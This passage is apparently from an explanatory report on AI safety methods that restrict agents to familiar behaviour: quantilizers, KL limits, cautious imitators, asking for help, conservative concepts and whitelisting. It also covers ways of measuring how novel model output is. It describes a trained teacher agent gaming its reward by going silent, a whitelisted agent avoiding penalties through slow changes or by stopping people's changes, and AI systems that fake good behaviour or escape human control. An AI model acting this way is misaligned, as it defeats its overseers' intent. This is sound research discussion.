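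| What the agent ranks | Choices in the task | How many times likelier harm can become |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 1 | 10 |
| Single commands | 50 | $10^{50}$ |
| Single tokens | 2,000 | $10^{2000}$ |

An agent can reach these limits. Suppose a disaster requires 50 particular commands in a row, and the base policy would choose each one with probability 1/10. The base policy then causes the disaster with probability $10^{-50}$. If each of those commands has the top score at its step, an agent that quantilizes command by command will choose all 50 and is certain to cause the disaster. An agent that quantilizes whole trajectories causes it with probability at most $10^{-49}$.

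Ranking whole trajectories is safer but harder, because the agent needs a good simulation of the server to compare complete runs before it carries one out. An agent that ranks single commands could keep the overall factor to 10 by choosing $q = 10^{-1/50}$, or about 0.955. But it would then discard only the worst 4.5% of options at each step, so it would hardly optimise at all. Promising that an agent draws from the best tenth of human behaviour therefore means little without specifying whether that is a tenth of tasks, commands or words.

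### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty to keep the model close to a base policy, which is usually a model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protects much less than it seems to, because a model can stay close to a prediction of what trusted people would do without staying close to what they would actually do.

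Suppose the server's human administrators never delete a folder that has no backup, but a model of them gives that deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence from the administrators to the model is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the administrators is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. Training an imitator makes the divergence from the administrators to the model small, but doesn't limit the divergence from the agent to the administrators.

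Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which uses a method called Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every program that could be predicting the humans' actions. A program $n$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler programs count for more, and the imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each program has predicted so far. An agent tries to get a high score while staying within a KL limit of this imitator for the rest of its life. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. The theorem is that once $E$ happens, some policy can get as close as we like to the best possible score while its divergence from the imitator is at most

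$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the scoring rule, $v$ is the score the policy has to beat, and $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The constant $d$ covers the code that searches through policies.

The proof pairs each program $\nu$ that predicts the humans with another program $\nu'$ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts that the humans will pursue the score almost perfectly. Writing $\nu'$ takes at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$. The two programs have made identical predictions because $E$ has never happened, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. When $E$ does happen, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total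 weight is on score-chasing. If the agent now chases the score, the imitator therefore gives its actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the agent gives them. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at most $\Delta$ bits in total, however long the agent goes on.

Like Goodman's "grue", the program $\nu'$ fits every past case and differs only in new ones. Most people ignore such possibilities. The imitator gives them a low weight, but an agent that searches for high scores can find and use them.

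### Why a simple new event is always available

The bound on $\Delta$ doesn't depend on how safe the humans were or on how much data the imitator has. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

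This is because a short description can pick out an event that first happens very late, such as the agent's $10^{100}$th action. The number of descriptions below a given length is finite, but as that length increases, the time until all the events they describe have occurred grows faster than any computable function. The result doesn't imply that the next simple event will happen soon, but many events with everyday descriptions do happen sooner, such as the first command of a new year or the first folder with more than a million files. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

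This gives a more useful kind of novelty than the exact string does. When the agent writes a new script of 100 tokens, "the agent has written exactly this script" is an unprecedented event, but at 2 bits per token it takes about 200 bits to describe. "The agent has written a script that isn't in its records" is much shorter, but it has already been true thousands of times. The theorem constrains the agent least after events that are both new and short to describe. Such an event can involve any property that a short program can check, including many that a safety team would never think of.

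The theorem is hard to turn into a forecast for real systems. Code for a search procedure probably takes hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language, while a limit of 20 nats is only 29 bits, so the theorem would not apply to a tight enough limit. The paper also considers whether KL divergence is a bad choice of measure, and finds that a common alternative, total variation distance, is worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of outcomes. If the limit is on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the score, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted humans.

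### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written chat with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the base policy. A small program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat, instead of the usual penalty per token, and built the agent so that it couldn't exceed the budget.

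With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The first empty turns used a lot of the budget because the base model rarely produces them. After a few, the base model gave further empty turns a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the chat. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the teacher to stay silent throughout, but it used nearly all of it to move toward silence.

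A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the base model would do about once in 22,000 chats. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

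In pairwise comparisons of chats, another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the untrained base model better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. When the researchers made the chats longer without raising the budget, the teacher was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. The average divergence per token fell, but the behaviour came no closer to the base model's. Even in the shorter chats, 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which sounds like a tight limit. As with quantilizers, the choice of unit can make a policy look much closer to familiar behaviour than it is.

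The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using its budget to switch to silence, a simple behaviour that people rarely show. But the chats began normally, with no unprecedented event to trigger the change. In the theory, the behaviour is simple because it is the best way to earn the reward, and that wasn't why silence was simple. The researchers say their systems were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. They did only seven training runs and left out one in which the agent had learned little. The outcome was a rude teacher, which they call bad but not catastrophic.

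### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

As a remedy, the paper proposes a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

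| | Log script | Storage script | Deletion | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the administrator | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the true demonstrator is one of the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator, which the ordinary imitator couldn't guarantee. The paired programs also no longer undermine this guarantee. After the new event, $\nu$ gives score-chasing no probability and $\nu'$ gives ordinary behaviour almost none, so if both are still plausible, the imitator asks for help, and the answer is evidence against at least one of them.

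In effect, this imitator treats two situations as the same when every plausible model predicts the same behaviour in both, so nobody has to measure the distance between them. In a toy example of how much help it might need, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

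The guarantee holds only if the demonstrator is among the models and the cut-off for plausibility is low enough to keep that model in the set. Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss something important. Someone also has to be available to help. An agent that stays close to human behaviour may give up some superhuman ability, and the guarantee doesn't protect against the demonstrator's own mistakes. If the administrators would have deleted the folder because they didn't know the backup had failed, the imitator may delete it too.

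### Asking for help when a state looks unfamiliar

Another approach measures familiarity directly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses actions using a default policy. The agent takes the chosen action if a mentor has already chosen the same one in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do.

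This is safe only if advice carries over between similar states, a condition they call *local generalization*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m(s)$ be what the mentor would do there. For some fixed number $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$, the condition is

$$|\mu(s,m(s)) - \mu(s,m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side is what the agent risks by using advice from $s'$ in $s$. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two states, so a wrong action copied from a state within $\varepsilon$ adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often.

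Whether the condition holds depends on how the states are encoded as points in space. In the paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps for anything over 3 mm, an encoding that records size as a plain number puts two very different cases close together and may break the condition. According to the paper, a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The theorem then holds, but the encoding has to reflect what is dangerous.

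The same thing happens on the server. Suppose the mentor would delete a folder with a backup but not one without, and that deleting the second folder carries a 50% risk of catastrophe. If the encoding records only a folder's name, size and age, the two folders can have identical coordinates. The left side of the condition is then 0.5 and the right side is zero, so no value of $L$ works. If the encoding adds a coordinate for backups and puts the folders a distance of 1 apart, $L = 0.5$ is enough for this pair. An agent that asks for help at any distance over 0.1 will now ask about the second folder. But if the engineer scales the new coordinate so that the distance is only 0.05, the agent will delete the folder without asking. The condition still holds with $L = 10$, but the allowed risk is then $L\varepsilon = 1$, a limit that no probability can exceed.

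The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or have the encoding, as long as it is given the distance to the nearest earlier case. But extra features raise the paper's limit on the number of questions, which grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for $n$ dimensions and $T$ steps. Leaving out the constants, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions for one dimension, 530,000 for ten and 930,000 for a hundred. The agent might ask far fewer in practice, but in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions the theorem guarantees very little independence within any realistic amount of time.

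### What happens without the condition

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that some such condition is necessary. If a single departure from the mentor's choice can be fatal, however similar the state is to earlier ones, the agent has to avoid every mistake. They proved that an agent that asks for help only occasionally can't do this, even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple and no opponent picks the exact inputs.

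Local generalization isn't enough by itself either. Another proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Local generalization keeps the risk from each mistake small, but the risks add up. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, at least 90% of the sections get no advice, so the agent guesses there and is wrong about half the time. The average mistake carries only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

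In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a later research agenda, Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic, and that the framework does not work without a mentor. In a video-game test, using several established anomaly detectors to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random. Plaut also describes a newer theorem for an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. The agent always declines in states that are too far from familiar ones. In closer states, it acts unless experience has shown that acting there goes badly. The theorem also relies on a measure of distance, and it assumes that rewards don't drop sharply between similar states.

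In one of Plaut's projects, the researchers told language-model agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or didn't know enough to judge them, an approach that doesn't require measuring distance. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Because the instruction is about consequences, an agent following it could stop before even an ordinary deletion. But the study didn't compare the instruction with a prompt that simply told agents to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

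### Conservative concepts

The methods so far compare actions or situations, but one can also ask an AI system to stay within familiar examples of its *goal*. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its makers show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them might also accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the examples involved poison. The makers could add a poisoned burrito as a bad example, but the machine might still use ricin or radioactive iodine.

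Yudkowsky suggests looking for a simple rule that accepts as little as possible. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept and 4, 14 and 28 don't, "odd numbers" is a simple rule, but it accepts −1 and $9^{999}$. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "primes from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts the least but is no longer simple, and a rule like it for burritos would reject every burrito that wasn't one of the examples. The hope is that ordinary burritos are alike in many ways that nobody thought to list, including not being poisonous.

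The boundary has to go around the things that cause the machine's observations. Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one of them is poisoned, so a narrow rule about images gives no protection. Similarly, a disk monitor shows the same free space whether an agent deleted duplicates or the only copy of some records. Yudkowsky also wants the plan to be conservative, so that the machine buys ingredients from a shop, for example, instead of building the burrito with nanomachines. The machine could flag any unusual step for a person to check. But a powerful optimiser might still find a dangerous case inside the boundary, and Yudkowsky accepts that a method people rely on this much can't have loopholes.

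Christiano (2016), another AI alignment researcher, questioned in a reply whether anyone needs to build this caution in. He felt "hopeless" about relying on the machine to extend the concept of a burrito correctly from a few examples. But suppose the makers can run a process that decides whether something is a burrito, and the machine is rewarded when its output passes. He argued that any machine able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will then do well by making only those, so it will learn to be careful by itself.

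Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof judge that recognised every poison. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the machine. A judge that checks 1% of the burritos can spend 50 times as much computing power on each as the machine did and still use half as much overall. He thought this was more likely but wasn't sure, and he said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

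A good judge would make familiarity much less important, since people could check a new storage method. Random checks help less with irreversible harm. If the agent deletes one irreplaceable folder, there is a 99% chance that the judge wasn't checking, and a check after the deletion would be too late.

### A list of permitted changes

*Whitelisting* applies the idea of familiarity to effects. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), starts with a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on the box it has to move. Nobody can list every bad side effect, so the designers show the robot examples of acceptable changes and penalise all others. The robot assigns probabilities to what each object is. If its action shifts those probabilities from a vase to a pile of fragments, and that change isn't on the whitelist, the robot receives a penalty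 proportional to the shift.

In another version, the robot represents each object as a point in a learned space, and its penalty for a change depends on how far that change is from the nearest permitted one. Turner tested the basic version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, in which an agent had to reach a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while an agent with the whitelist broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

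This comes closer to consequence novelty than any rule about commands, but the list still needs categories. Turner points out that the method would not penalize passing strong magnets over a hard drive, because the drive would still exist even though its data had been erased. To protect the records on the server, the categories would have to include files, their contents and whether another copy exists. The categories can also change as the agent learns. An agent that must not break up a tiled floor might come to see it as many separate tiles, and then removing one would no longer count as breaking anything.

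Permitted changes can also combine. Turner's list allows a change from A to C whenever it allows A to B and B to C. An administrator might allow the agent to turn log files into archives and to delete archives, intending it to delete only old ones. If the categories don't record age, the agent is also allowed to compress this morning's logs and delete them. The agent can avoid penalties by making changes so slowly that it mistakes them for sensor noise, and it may try to stop people from making changes that aren't on the list. Turner thought the method could help with short- and medium-term systems but was sceptical that it would hold up for much more capable ones.

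### When good behaviour carries over

All these methods assume that the unfamiliar is dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks good behaviour may carry over to unfamiliar cases well enough to make this less of a worry. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current training gives AI systems strange motives that produce good behaviour in training and disastrous behaviour elsewhere. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but thinks it takes a separate argument to show that these would lead to disaster.

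An AI system with a strange motive will behave oddly on *some* inputs. To be safe, it only has to avoid harmful failures on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a real chance to escape human control. Image classifiers seem to recognise cats differently from people, and carefully altered pictures can fool them, but they may still be reliable enough on ordinary new photographs. Carlsmith suspects that choosing an option that fits an instruction is similar to choosing a picture with a cat in it, though he says he isn't an expert on the evidence.

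Carlsmith also distinguishes recognising a new cat from producing the most cat-like image possible. The second task requires a much more accurate concept, because the search tends to find images where the system's idea of a cat differs from ours. He hopes that honesty and obedience can work like recognition. An honest person rejects the dishonest options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, without trying to be as honest as possible. A system with a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty", might reject the same options in every case that matters.

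This is where Carlsmith differs most from the researchers who worry about optimisers. The silent teacher was searching for reward, not filtering its options through a concept of good teaching, and it found behaviour that the KL limit allowed but nobody wanted. An agent on the server might reject any command that would destroy irreplaceable data, or it might search for deletions that its idea of "irreplaceable" doesn't cover. Carlsmith recognises the danger of that kind of search, and he accepts that people will want some systems to pursue long-term results tenaciously, which makes it more likely.

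Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith answers that developers might be able to shrink the gap. They could increase a system's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it riskier work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks. If the system can't tell which tasks are in the sample, the tasks outside it aren't out of distribution in the usual sense. This argument still relies partly on familiarity, but it requires much less of it than a rule against anything new would.

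The central difficulty in Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* is that nobody can test the most dangerous cases directly. He notes that people sometimes trust without such a test, as when he feels sure that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance. An AI system might be harder to trust because it could be faking good behaviour, or because new abilities could change how it acts. Carlsmith offers no measurements, and says of relying on AI systems with strange motives that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it."

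Still, his argument suggests how to choose features. If an agent keeps refusing to destroy irreplaceable records when the programming language, the file system and the wording of the request all change, a safety team has less reason to treat those changes as warnings. If the agent stops refusing when a user says the matter is urgent, the feature map should include urgency, even if the word is common in the training data.

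## Comparing outputs with the training data

Finding out whether a phrase is common in the training data requires searching trillions of tokens. Researchers have built tools that do this in milliseconds, at least for models whose developers publish their data. Most of these tools look for exact matches, so they measure surface novelty. Some newer ones look for similar meanings.

### Searching trillions of tokens

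The usual unit is the *n-gram*, a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. An output's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that occur nowhere in the corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) gives an example in which the corpus is the two words "hello" and "world", each letter is a token, and the output is "lloyd". Only the "y" is new, so the novelty of single letters is one in five. Of the two-letter runs, "ll" and "lo" occur in "hello" but "oy" and "yd" don't occur in either word, so the novelty is two in four. For three-letter runs it is two in three, and both four-letter runs are new. Novelty can't fall as $n$ grows, because any run that contains a new shorter run is itself new.

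A table of every n-gram and its count is practical only for short runs. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of 5-grams for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer runs would need far more. It uses a *suffix array* instead, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the order is "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca", "ca". All occurrences of a passage are next to each other in this list, like the four entries that begin with "a". A program can find the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, and then count the entries from one to the other. With 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 halvings. The engine needs 7 bytes of storage per token and counts a passage of any length in under 20 milliseconds on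 average. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens in all.

Rusty-DAWG, the tool that Merrill and colleagues built, stores the corpus as a graph. The program follows the graph's arrows as it reads an output one token at a time, recording the length of the longest passage that ends at each token and also occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd", those lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The search time doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, but the graph takes up 29 bytes per corpus token, or nearly 10 terabytes for the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens.

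### How much models copy

The first systematic study of copying in ordinary generated text used much smaller corpora. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested four models. Three were small models of different designs, trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. The fourth was GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. Each model continued 1,000 passages that were not in its training data, and the researchers compared its continuations with the original human-written ones.

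In the Wikipedia articles, 6% of the word pairs people wrote were new, compared with 2% to 3% of the models' pairs. For runs of three words, the figures were 31% for people and 17% to 22% for the models. Runs longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the people's. One model, Transformer-XL, also gave 83% of its sentences a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, and GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness". But GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, so a low average rate of copying doesn't show that a particular output is new.

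Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale and found the opposite pattern. Their main model was Pythia-12B, trained on the Pile, and the human texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

| Length of run | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

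Pythia's text was slightly more novel than human text in short runs of words and less novel in long ones. The researchers suggest that the larger models and corpora may explain the difference from the earlier study. The two studies also selected words differently, as McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most probable next words. When the models could choose from the whole vocabulary, their text was more novel than human text at every length, but the writing was worse.

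The 1% of 100-token runs that weren't new can hardly be coincidences. Merrill and colleagues used a counting argument like the one at the start of this report to calculate that nearly all runs of 23 tokens or more should be new unless the model copies. Much of what Pythia copied was boilerplate. One run of 64 tokens came from the Apache software licence and occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Another, a list of Linux sound libraries, occurs 213,000 times.

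Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's own validation set as the human baseline. That set is supposed to be separate from the training data, but a quarter of the documents they sampled shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% matched it for their full 1,000 tokens. A team that used this baseline would greatly overestimate how much people copy and would overlook a lot of copying by the model.

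How much a model copies also depends on how its users run it, even when what it has learned stays the same. *Temperature* controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, 71% of Pythia's 10-token runs were new, compared with 93% at the standard setting of 1. *Beam search*, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall, produced a document containing a run of 408 tokens from the training data. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) roughly doubled the number of new 4-grams by pushing a model away from probable words, in a small test against the training corpus of OLMo-2, another open model.

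### Nonsense is new too

Merrill and colleagues point out that the phrase "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" doesn't occur in Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, so it counts as a novel 4-gram. Random words would do even better. To deal with this, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combined originality $o$, the share of n-grams unseen in training, with a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1. Their measure is the harmonic mean,

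$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}.$$

The harmonic mean of originality and quality is low if either is low. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 scores about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53. A good poem copied word for word scores zero because its originality is zero.

An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization*, describes the tests in detail. The models finished children's stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with everyday objects. GPT-4o scored the quality of their answers, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62. The researchers counted runs of four to six tokens, because nearly all shorter runs occur in the training data and hardly any longer ones do. When they raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2, the share of unseen runs kept rising, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as the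 text turned into nonsense.

Including quality in a measure of novelty can reverse the conclusion about model size. Merrill and colleagues found that larger models' text was less novel. Its average longest match with the training data was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 for the largest. Padmakumar and colleagues, whose measure included quality, found that larger models' text was more novel because it was better written. They also found that text from some models without instruction training was less novel than human text from the web.

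This fix is less useful for safety than for judging poetry. A literary judge can ignore gibberish, but an operator would want to know if an agent started writing it on a live server, because the agent may be malfunctioning.

### A paraphrase under two feature maps

Even with a quality score, counting n-grams makes a paraphrase look new. Suppose the training data contains this advice:

> Before you delete an old folder, check that a backup exists. If there is no backup, copy the folder to another disk first.

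A model writes:

> You should check that a directory you no longer use has a backup before removing it. If it doesn't, you should save the files on a second drive before erasing them.

The two paragraphs give the same advice, but the longest run of words they share is "a backup exists". Another model could copy the original paragraph but swap two words, so that it tells the reader to check that *no* backup exists, and to copy the folder if there is *a* backup. The table shows how many runs of words in each new paragraph also occur in the original, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

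| Length of run | Paraphrase | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 of 27 | 23 of 23 |
| 2 words | 2 of 26 | 20 of 22 |
| 3 words | 1 of 25 | 15 of 21 |
| 4 words | 0 of 24 | 12 of 20 |

By 4-grams, the harmless paraphrase is completely new and the dangerous advice is 60% familiar.

Embeddings can be used to compare the paragraphs by meaning. *Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A simplified embedding might have three numbers, for how much a text is about backups, deletion and cooking. The original might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the paraphrase (0.7, 0.7, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.985, so the distance between them, which is 1 minus the similarity, is 0.015. A soup recipe at (0, 0.1, 0.9) would be 0.93 away from the original.

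This toy embedding matches the paraphrase to the original, but it also gives the reversed advice the same coordinates because the topics are the same. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and capture more than the topic, but they can still put a sentence very close to its opposite.

### Distance to the nearest training document

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, turned this idea into a measure for whole training corpora. They define the novelty of an output $y$ as its distance from the most similar document $d$ in the corpus $C$:

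$$\min_{d \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding. One close match is enough to make an output familiar, however unusual it is compared with everything else.

Comparing every output closely with every document would take too long, so the method starts with a rough search. It cuts the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, embeds each one, and finds the 100 chunks nearest to the output. A slower, more precise program then takes pieces of the output, 50 to 500 tokens long, compares them token by token with those 100 chunks, and keeps the best score for each piece.

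The raw scores are hard to interpret because they vary with length and subject, even for human writing that is certainly not in the corpus. The method therefore divides each score by the median score of such writing on the same kind of task and at the same length. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as new human text usually is. A higher result means it is closer, and so less novel.

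Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. Preparing the corpora took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but later searches take little computing time. When the models continued a human document after reading 1,000 tokens of it, SmolLM's text scored about 1 and SmolLM2's slightly higher. When they wrote with no context, their text was closer to the training data, though this closeness generally decreased as the passages got longer. The researchers conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than exact matching had suggested.

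Novelty also depended on the task. Correct answers to school mathematics problems stayed close to the training data, since there are few ways to set out a short calculation. Correct answers to general questions and rewritten texts were more novel. On all three tasks, SmolLM2 models trained to follow instructions produced more novel answers than the versions without that training. The evidence for the older SmolLM models was much weaker, and their mathematics answers showed no such effect. The difference was large when the two larger SmolLM2 models answered a question about swallowing gum. The version without instruction training wrote "Swallowing gum is not harmful" and scored 4.88, while the instruction-trained version warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. Both answers counted as correct on the benchmark, although they give very different advice.

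A novelty score depends heavily on which data the output is compared with. In another example, the instruction-trained model was asked how many people are in its family and replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This stock chatbot answer scored 0.52, which counted as quite novel. The researchers had searched only the pretraining data, and the model had probably learned the answer in later training. A refusal that a developer deliberately taught could look new for the same reason.

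Davydov and colleagues also worried that nonsense would score as novel because it is unlike anything in the corpus. So they kept only correct answers to the mathematics problems and general questions, and only those rewritten texts that were similar enough to a reference version. For the writing without context, they read 50 samples from each SmolLM2 model and removed the incoherent ones, zero to eight per model, which did not change the trends. They also had one person judge which of two correct answers was more novel or creative for 149 questions, and the person agreed with the scores 83% of the time. This is modest support, since every pair compared the same two models, whose scores were already known to differ a lot.

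The choice of human baseline affected some results. Comparing the answers with a different set of approved human answers reversed the order of two of the instruction-trained models. The researchers recommend using the scores to compare whole sets of outputs, not to judge a single output.

### Copies of code

Programmers can change a copied script more thoroughly than a copied paragraph without changing what it does. Software researchers distinguish four types of copy, or *clones*. The definitions here follow *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025), a study of detecting training data in coding models. The examples use the script that compresses old log files.

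| Clone type | What can differ from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | The same script with new comments |
| Type 2 | Also names and fixed values | "old_logs" becomes "to_pack", and 30 days becomes 60 |
| Type 3 | Also some of the statements | The script now prints each file's name |
| Type 4 | The whole text, but not what it does | The same job in a different style of code |

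The line between types 3 and 4 is unclear, so some researchers use a similarity score instead. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) describes a scheme in which pairs scoring 0.9 or more are very strong type 3 clones, and pairs scoring under 0.5 are either weak type 3 or type 4. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise every type 4 clone.

The types rank scripts by how much their text differs, which can be a very misleading measure of danger. Type 2 clones can differ in fixed values such as file paths, so a command that deletes a folder of temporary files is a type 2 clone of one that deletes the folder of irreplaceable records. A type 4 clone of the log script shares none of its text but is just as safe.

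An exact search misses copied code once a few variables are renamed. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues measured this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), using fragments from the training data of StarCoder2, a coding model. They replaced some of the repeated names with random strings to imitate a model adapting code to a user's project, then searched for each fragment's source among 100,000 snippets. The experiment measures how well tools trace copies, but it can't show how often models make them because no model wrote the fragments.

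They compared their own tool with OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches to an output (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Their tool uses an embedding to pick 100 candidates and then ranks them by *fingerprints*. To make fingerprints, a program removes comments and spaces, cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, and keeps a sample of them. Two scripts can share many fingerprints even if no long run of text matches. In the scores below, a tool gets 100% if it always ranks the true source first, and a source ranked second counts for half as much.

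| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Embedding and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

A fragment of 60 tokens is about six lines long and contains around 16 uses of names. Each replaced name breaks the match, leaving short pieces that many other scripts also contain. Fragments of 7 tokens rarely include a replaced name, so exact matching does better on them. The comparison may slightly favour the newer tool, because only half of its fragments seem to have gone through the renaming step. However, the tool's average score fell by only 4 percentage points when the chance of replacing each eligible name rose from 10% to 60%.

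Gurioli and colleagues left out clones of types 3 and 4 because code that a model has rewritten so heavily may draw on many sources, in which case no single source is the right answer. Tracing works best when a model has copied something almost exactly, so it is little help in judging whether a heavily rewritten script uses a new method.

### What a safety team can use

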